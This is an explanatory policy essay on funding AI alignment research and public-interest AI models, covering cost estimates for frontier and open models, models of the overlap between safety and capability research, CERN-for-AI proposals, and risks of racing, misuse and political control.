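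A partnership could reduce these risks by asking for a signed contract, a year's notice before support ends, and code that runs on more than one kind of chip. It could also cap each donor's share, as DNDi does, and count donated computing towards the cap. A contract for model access should let researchers publish their findings without the company's approval, after a short delay for fixing security flaws. A company that refused these terms could still be a useful donor, but the partnership shouldn't build a project that couldn't continue without that company.

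### Results that anyone can use

Publishing alignment results should be simpler than licensing a drug, since an AI developer doesn't need a factory to use a published method. Ammann writes that the tools Safeguarded AI pays for are open-source or "permissively licensed" by default, although teams applying them may keep some work proprietary. In its guidance, the Alignment Project asks applicants how they will share their findings but sets no licence terms. It also offers to introduce them to private investors, who may prefer some secrecy.

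Companies may not use an alignment method even if it is free. If it makes a model 10% slower, a company in a close race may ignore it, and AI has no equivalent of a health ministry to order it. Even pretomanid needed further studies to persuade health ministries. An alignment partnership could ask each company that contributes models to test successful methods on its newest system and publish the results. A company that chose not to adopt a method would have to explain why.

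Open publication also spreads any findings that make AI more capable. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to Stanford physicists who want to make training more predictable, and who will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. ARIA expects AI companies to use its free tools to train models that reason better, and calls this a "win-win" because better models would then make the tools more useful. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that capability and safety "must advance together". Critics worry that money donors intend only for safety will also advance capability.

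### Measuring the overlap with capability research

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) works out when this overlap would defeat the purpose of the funding. It proposes an organisation that helps AI companies share computing and data, charges them for the extra danger their faster progress creates, and spends the fees on alignment research. A charge equal to the harm done to others is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

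The overlap, *ρ*, runs from 0 for pure safety work to 1 for pure capability work. Kapelko takes the measure from *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues. They took many models' scores on many tests, extracted the single factor that best explained the differences (roughly, general ability), and checked how closely each safety test's scores correlated with it. In Kapelko's model, a share *ρ* of the money speeds up the race and the rest speeds up safety research.

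The example below uses invented numbers in a version of the model where safety knowledge accumulates over time. Without any leakage, companies would deploy dangerous systems in ten years. Pure safety research with a budget of $1 billion a year would be ready in eight, while the same amount of pure capability research would double the companies' pace. If a fund spends *X* billion dollars a year, then

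$$\text{years until safety is ready}=\frac{8}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)X}}\qquad \text{years until deployment}=\frac{10}{1+\rho X}$$

| Spending a year | Safety ready, 20% overlap | Deployment, 20% overlap | Safety ready, 50% overlap | Deployment, 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 8.9 years | 8.3 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| $5bn | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 5.1 years | 2.9 years |
| $40bn | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 0.5 years |

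At 20% overlap, spending $5 billion a year finishes safety research in time, but $1 billion is too little and $40 billion is too much. The higher figure fails because the leak grows in proportion to spending, while safety research speeds up only with the square root of spending. Above an overlap of about 28%, no amount of money finishes the research in time. Kapelko's simpler version also has a critical overlap, but below it there is no upper limit on how much a fund can usefully spend.

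These results depend heavily on how much the leaked research helps companies. Companies already spend so much that another $1 billion would probably not double their pace. If it added only 1% to their pace, a fund with 50% overlap and $5 billion a year would have safety ready in 5.1 years, with deployment in 9.8. On that assumption, a fund the size of the Alignment Project could hardly affect the race through its spending alone. A single idea could matter much more. For example, a training method that researchers developed partly for safety helped make ChatGPT popular.

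The measure is also a poor guide to individual grants. Kapelko doesn't apply it to any real portfolio. A safety score can rise with general ability because more capable models make fewer mistakes, even if the research behind the score didn't help anyone build one. A mathematical theorem has no score, but it might lead to a faster way to train models. A committee would do better to ask reviewers to say who would use a result, and for what, before deciding whether to publish it in full.

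Kapelko replies that donors, governments and companies already pay for alignment research without measuring the overlap, so that a partnership that measured it badly would choose roughly the same projects as they do now, and one that measured it well would choose better ones. This is persuasive if the partnership redirects money that donors would have spent on alignment anyway. If it attracts new money that would not otherwise have gone to alignment, a portfolio with a high overlap could do more harm than having no partnership.

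## Paying for a public-interest frontier model

An alignment partnership could start with tens of millions of pounds, but *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a public laboratory able to build frontier models would cost about $500 billion over four years.

Many supporters of public AI want something less ambitious than a frontier model. Some would accept a fully open model, whose developers publish its training data and methods as well as its weights, even if it were less capable than the best private models. University researchers may only need computing power for their own experiments. A frontier project can conflict with these aims. Leicht, for example, would take over government supercomputers that researchers now use so that the frontier laboratory could start work sooner.

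### What each would cost

Leicht assumes that a frontier laboratory needs about 3 million advanced chips, roughly as many as one large American AI company has planned to install. Buying them and housing them in data centres would cost $275 billion to $300 billion. Staff would cost another $65 billion, because the laboratory would have to pay in cash what private companies pay in shares. He also budgets $80 billion for energy subsidies, payments to communities near the data centres and other measures to keep voters' support.

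He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, and some of them don't add up. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, but over four years they would cost less than $5 billion. He allows $3 billion for electricity, although running the data centres at full power would cost about $3.9 billion in a single year at $80 per megawatt-hour. These errors hardly change the total, since chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

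OpenAI's finances suggest that the total is at least the right order of magnitude. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. That loss and revenue of $10 billion imply costs of nearly $21 billion in three months, about fourteen times the whole pneumococcal vaccine commitment. Four years at that rate would cost $334 billion. This includes serving OpenAI's many users, which a new public laboratory wouldn't have to do at first, though it would have to catch up.

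A fully open model can be much cheaper. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, another name for weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the final run needed about

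$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=6.3\times10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 4.4 million hours to complete the final training run. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $13 million. Developers also have to pay for the experiments that precede it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, estimates in *Open by design* (2026) that exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort. If the final run were the other 18%, computing would cost about $73 million in total. A hundred staff at $300,000 a year for two years would add $60 million.

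Public computing for researchers falls between the two. The European Union's AI Factories programme provides supercomputers for researchers and start-ups. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki called for about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, which they described as roughly ten times the programme's size. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) budgeted about €25 billion for data centres, or €125,000 a unit if they also planned to buy 200,000. At that price, 20,000 units would cost €2.5 billion, or $2.9 billion.

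The table compares the three. The first column uses Leicht's figures, and the others use the calculations above, with a staff of 100 in each case.

| | Frontier laboratory | Public computing | One fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $300bn–$325bn | $2.9bn | $73m |
| Electricity and grid | $13bn | $0.2bn | Included in computing |
| Staff | $65bn | $0.1bn | $60m |
| Voter support, company purchases, outside AI agents | $108bn | – | – |
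| Total | About $500bn | $3.2bn | $133m |
| Period | Four years | Four years | Two years |

For the price of the frontier laboratory, governments could pay for more than 150 public computing programmes or 3,700 fully open models.

### Why a model is unlike a vaccine

A good vaccine can stay useful for decades, but a frontier model loses its lead quickly. MenAfriVac was developed once and has protected people against group A meningitis since 2010. Leicht expects a new frontier model to help its owner for about three months. A laboratory spending $125 billion a year would therefore be paying about $31 billion for each three-month lead. It would also have to replace its AI chips, which Petropoulos and colleagues estimate last four years on average.

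A model also costs money each time somebody uses it, because every answer takes computing power, whereas one course of a vaccine can protect a child for years. If 50 million people each asked a free public model ten questions a day, at a fifth of a cent per question, the operator would spend $365 million a year. That is nearly three times the cost of developing the open model in the table. AI agents that work for hours on a task would cost far more. Charging users would cover the cost, but the model would then look much more like its private competitors.

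Drug companies neglected sleeping sickness because its patients were poor, whereas AI companies compete to sell frontier models. A public model therefore benefits people only through what it adds to the private models they can already use. The non-profit behind the dapivirine ring had a similar problem when a drug company developed a more effective way to prevent HIV. Some AI companies give their models away to win market share, so being free wouldn't be enough to set a public model apart.

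A public model could still be useful where private models are weak or unreliable. It could work in languages with few paying customers, or let researchers study which data produced a fault. It could also give a country an alternative if it lost access to foreign models.

### A model as insurance

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, its leading model at the time. Leicht argues that if such models become essential to economies and armies, and allies can't rely on access to American ones, they will need their own frontier model. He sees little use for a cheaper model that stays some months behind, because it wouldn't be good enough if the United States blocked access to the best models, and countries could buy American models if it didn't.

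This leaves out shorter interruptions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after it disappeared, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A hospital that uses AI to draft letters could manage for three weeks with a model a year behind the frontier, but a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with the newest models probably couldn't. So the case for spending $500 billion depends on how long governments expect to be without access and which tasks they need a model for.

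Leicht himself doubts that any group of governments will pay. He presents the plan partly to show what catching up would take, and for now he prefers that countries negotiate access to American models.

### Two plans for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries built together because none could easily afford its machines alone. Several people have proposed an equivalent for AI, but they disagree about what it should do.

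Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Its members would be EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The EU, the member governments and private partners would pay most of the initial cost. Later the institution could also raise money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power.

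Each member country would appoint a political representative to the governing board. Votes would partly reflect how much each country had paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. If votes matched payments exactly, with Germany paying 25% and France 15%, the two countries could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The board would approve strategy and appoint an executive director, who would run the research without daily political interference. Companies could advise the board but would have no vote.

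The institution would release its first models openly. If later models became too dangerous to release openly, it would license their weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely. The public would therefore have the least access to the most capable models, even though those models would make the institution a frontier laboratory.

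€35 billion may well not be enough to build a frontier model. Each GB200 unit contains two AI processors, so 200,000 units would provide 400,000, less than a seventh of the number Leicht thinks necessary. Petropoulos and colleagues argued in early 2025 that money might not decide the race, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with relatively few resources. Leicht replies that the low published costs of Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out experiments and the AI agents that help with the research.

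Experiments alone don't explain the difference. If a final run cost $5 million and experiments took up 82% of the effort, the whole project would cost only $28 million. Leicht's estimate depends mainly on his assumption that a newcomer needs as much computing power as a leading American company. If a better method could replace much of that computing, the European plan might be enough. But he points out that the richest companies also have the most resources to find such a method.

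Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the leading companies and countries merge their AI efforts into one civilian project. The project would first build data centres secure enough to prevent the theft of a model. Its members would then work together on safety and agree how much risk to accept before combining their resources to build much more capable AI. They would share the benefits worldwide, for instance by distributing weaker versions of the models.

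Brundage would ideally have the United States lead from the start, and he thinks the project can't put off the question of China's involvement for long. He suggests starting small. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. For example, a company could promise 20% of its computing power on condition that rivals with most of the industry's computing power did the same, so that it would run little risk of slowing down alone.

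He gives no budget and does not say how companies would make money from the results. That is a serious gap, because the companies he hopes to recruit have investors and large expenses. His plan also needs the agreement of the companies and countries with the most to lose by joining, whereas the European plan needs only governments that are already behind.

### AI as shared infrastructure

Other supporters compare AI with roads, electricity or the early web. Ayah Bdeir, who runs the non-profit Current AI, argues that a technology that will affect everyone needs a public alternative. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, told a planning workshop that infrastructure tends to become open over time, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*.

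The economic argument is strongest for research. The US National Science Foundation says that building and studying powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford. Sharing results could reduce the total cost. If five universities each developed a model of Apertus's size independently, together they would spend about $300 million on exploratory computing. If published results let four of them skip half of that work, they would save about $120 million. Private companies could also gain from these results, but they have little reason to publish their own.

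The comparison to infrastructure is weaker for the models themselves, because few people want to use a three-year-old model, while a road built 30 years ago still carries traffic. Data sets, training methods and tests last longer than models, so the comparison fits them better.

Project Tapestry is an attempt to share the work of training as well. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants countries and institutions to train one base model together without handing over sensitive data. Each site trains the model on its own data and shares only the updated weights, which the project merges. Every partner can then adapt the resulting model and own the adapted version.

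AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, released on 1 September. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models in this way. When one site lost its connection, the others kept working. But halving the number of merges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.

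These problems matter because the project is meant to help institutions with unequal equipment. Frequent merging needs good networks, and a partner with few chips may contribute little to the shared model. The project also tested whether training a model on a country's cultural material would make it reflect that country's values. The model's answers to values surveys changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly.

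AI Alliance announced that India's BharatGen, a company that develops AI for Indian languages, has committed to anchor the project. The partners plan to finish a small base model by the end of 2026. They will attempt a frontier model from summer 2027 only if they can get enough computing power, data and capital. Training together lets them pool these resources but doesn't reduce the total they need.

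### What the money has bought so far

Current AI, a non-profit, has over $400 million in commitments, including €100 million from the French government, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its other backers include Google DeepMind, Salesforce and the Ford and MacArthur foundations. By July 2026 it had made its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is less than 1% of the commitments, though it also spends money on its own projects.

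One of those projects is Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Another is Alpha Chat, an open chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks from models, safety tools and computing power they already had. Neither is meant to match frontier models. Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied that scale is "not always the measure", which is probably true for a device that works offline in a village.

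The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for Ai2 to build open models for scientists. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's contribution as technology, resources and expertise. The project will last five years, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending $152 million, the project's total funding, about every 16 hours.

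Ai2 began using the project's new computing cluster in May 2026. It had already released Molmo 2, which understands images and video. An 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. Another model, Olmo Hybrid, matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. Ai2 publishes this work in full, so other researchers can check and reuse it.

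Ai2's models are still well behind the frontier. GeekWire reported that when Ai2 released its main language model, Olmo 3, in November 2025, it said the model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 was then 16 months old. Apertus, released two months before Olmo 3, was roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. Both projects let people study how training data affect a model, but neither gave the public a model as good as the best private ones.

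### Testing the medical funding methods

Product development partnerships and advance market commitments both need someone to specify the product and someone to use it. For AI, the answers differ with the aim:

| Aim | Who could specify it | Who would buy or use it | How often the specification must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Governments, by comparison with the best private model | Governments, then companies | Every few months |
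| Fully open model | Researchers, schools and hospitals | Public bodies and researchers | Perhaps twice a year |
| Public computing | Researchers and engineers | Researchers, at the funder's expense | When the chips need replacing, about every four years |

A partnership could manage a portfolio of open models. Its product profile might require a model to have fully published training data, perform well in certain languages and be small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. These requirements would change slowly, even if the required level of ability rose. The partnership could assemble the product from different organisations' work, as Current AI did with Alpha Chat.

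Its committee would also have an advantage over the committees that reviewed HIV vaccines. Because models tend to improve predictably with more data and computing, developers can learn a lot from a small training run before paying for a large one. A trial run using 1% of the computing in Apertus's final run would cost about $130,000, so the committee could try ten designs for $1.3 million and spend $13 million only on the best. Some abilities and faults might still appear only in the larger model.

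A partnership at the frontier couldn't spread its risk this way, because nobody could afford several $500 billion laboratories. It would have to choose one laboratory and keep paying for it.

An advance market commitment would suit a frontier model even less. Suppose a company spent $125 billion at the end of each year for four years, its investors wanted a 15% return, and it had an even chance of success. To break even, its reward in billions of dollars would have to be

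$$\frac{125\times(1+1.15+1.15^2+1.15^3)}{0.5}\approx1{,}250$$

Commercial sales could cover part of this $1.25 trillion, but a company that expected large enough sales wouldn't need the commitment.

The specification would also go out of date. Donors took 28 months to turn their pledges for pneumococcal vaccines into legal agreements. If each frontier model leads for three months, about nine would take the lead in that time. If donors required a model as good as today's best, they might pay for something nobody wanted. If they required it to match the best private model on the day of delivery, the developer's rivals would control how hard the target was to reach. A committee for AI models would also have to keep tightening the requirements, so companies would lose the protection of a standard that nobody can raise.

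A commitment for a fully open model is more realistic. A developer that spent $133 million, with an even chance of success and a two-year wait, would need a reward of about $350 million to expect a 15% annual return. Donors could provide almost that, after discounting at the same rate, by paying $150 a year for three years for each of a million public employees who used the model. They would have to pay the developer directly, because any company could run an open model and charge for the service. Schools and hospitals would pay the running costs themselves, which would show whether they found the model useful. But if a better private model came out first, they might choose it instead, and the developer would lose its reward.

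A subscription might work better for a model that a country keeps as insurance. The government could pay a fixed yearly fee for a model it could run on its own computers, just as the NHS pays a fixed yearly fee for reserve antibiotics. The developer would earn the fee by updating the model and passing regular tests, so it wouldn't need to win customers from private companies. The government could cancel if the model fell too far behind.

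The chips for public computing already exist, and a funder can buy them or rent time on them without a purchase commitment or a development partnership. Britain's advance order for new AI chips suits public computing better than it would suit a public model, because the government will use the hardware itself.

### Racing, misuse and political control

A public frontier laboratory could make the AI race worse by adding another competitor, as the competition model predicts. Reddel and Pataki reply that their proposed laboratory would avoid dangerous competition because it would serve society rather than shareholders. This is only partly convincing, because they also want it to catch up with American and Chinese companies and win a large market share. Governments can race for national advantage as companies do for profit. Leicht's proposed laboratory would even hire researchers from the leading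 companies, partly for the techniques they would bring.

Brundage's plan deals better with the race between developers, because it would replace several competitors with one project. If that project had a large lead, it could slow down when safety work fell behind. How long it could wait would depend on the companies and countries outside it. A fully open model well behind the frontier would add little to the race, though private companies could use any new training methods its developers published.

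Open weights create a different danger because developers can't take them back once they are released, and users can remove a model's safeguards. The staged release that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would reduce this risk, as long as the institution recognised a dangerous model before releasing it. For a model like Apertus, the added danger is probably small because criminals can already download more capable models from private companies, but this argument becomes weaker as public models improve.

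Some critics worry that governments would control the technology for their own ends. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could concentrate power, and he wants to separate control of the models from the place where they run. More people would have to approve the most important decisions, and randomly selected citizens might make some of them. He is unsure what to do about military uses. He suggests that a spy agency such as America's National Security Agency could test the project's defences, but admits that close involvement by such agencies could look like a takeover or become one.

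Petropoulos and colleagues propose two expert boards that would advise the governments and audit the institution, with some of the findings made public. But the governments' representatives would appoint the first members of both boards and approve their successors, and no outside body would formally oversee the representatives. If the member governments agreed to use a model for surveillance, the experts could object but could not stop them.

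A public laboratory could also be slow and ineffective. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend the legal form that the EU used for EuroHPC, its supercomputing body, which began operating ten months after it was proposed. But by the end of 2023 EuroHPC had only 36 staff, which it blamed on a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of hiring specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues think the new institution could avoid staff shortages if it had fewer restrictions on pay and recruitment. Brundage would leave private companies the work they do better, and would plan in advance how to close the project if it failed.

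Even a well-run laboratory outside the United States would depend on American chips. The US government could block their export, as the Indian government did with COVAX's vaccines. Leicht suggests that the laboratory's member countries could threaten to withhold things that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up bargaining power that could otherwise help those countries secure access to American models.
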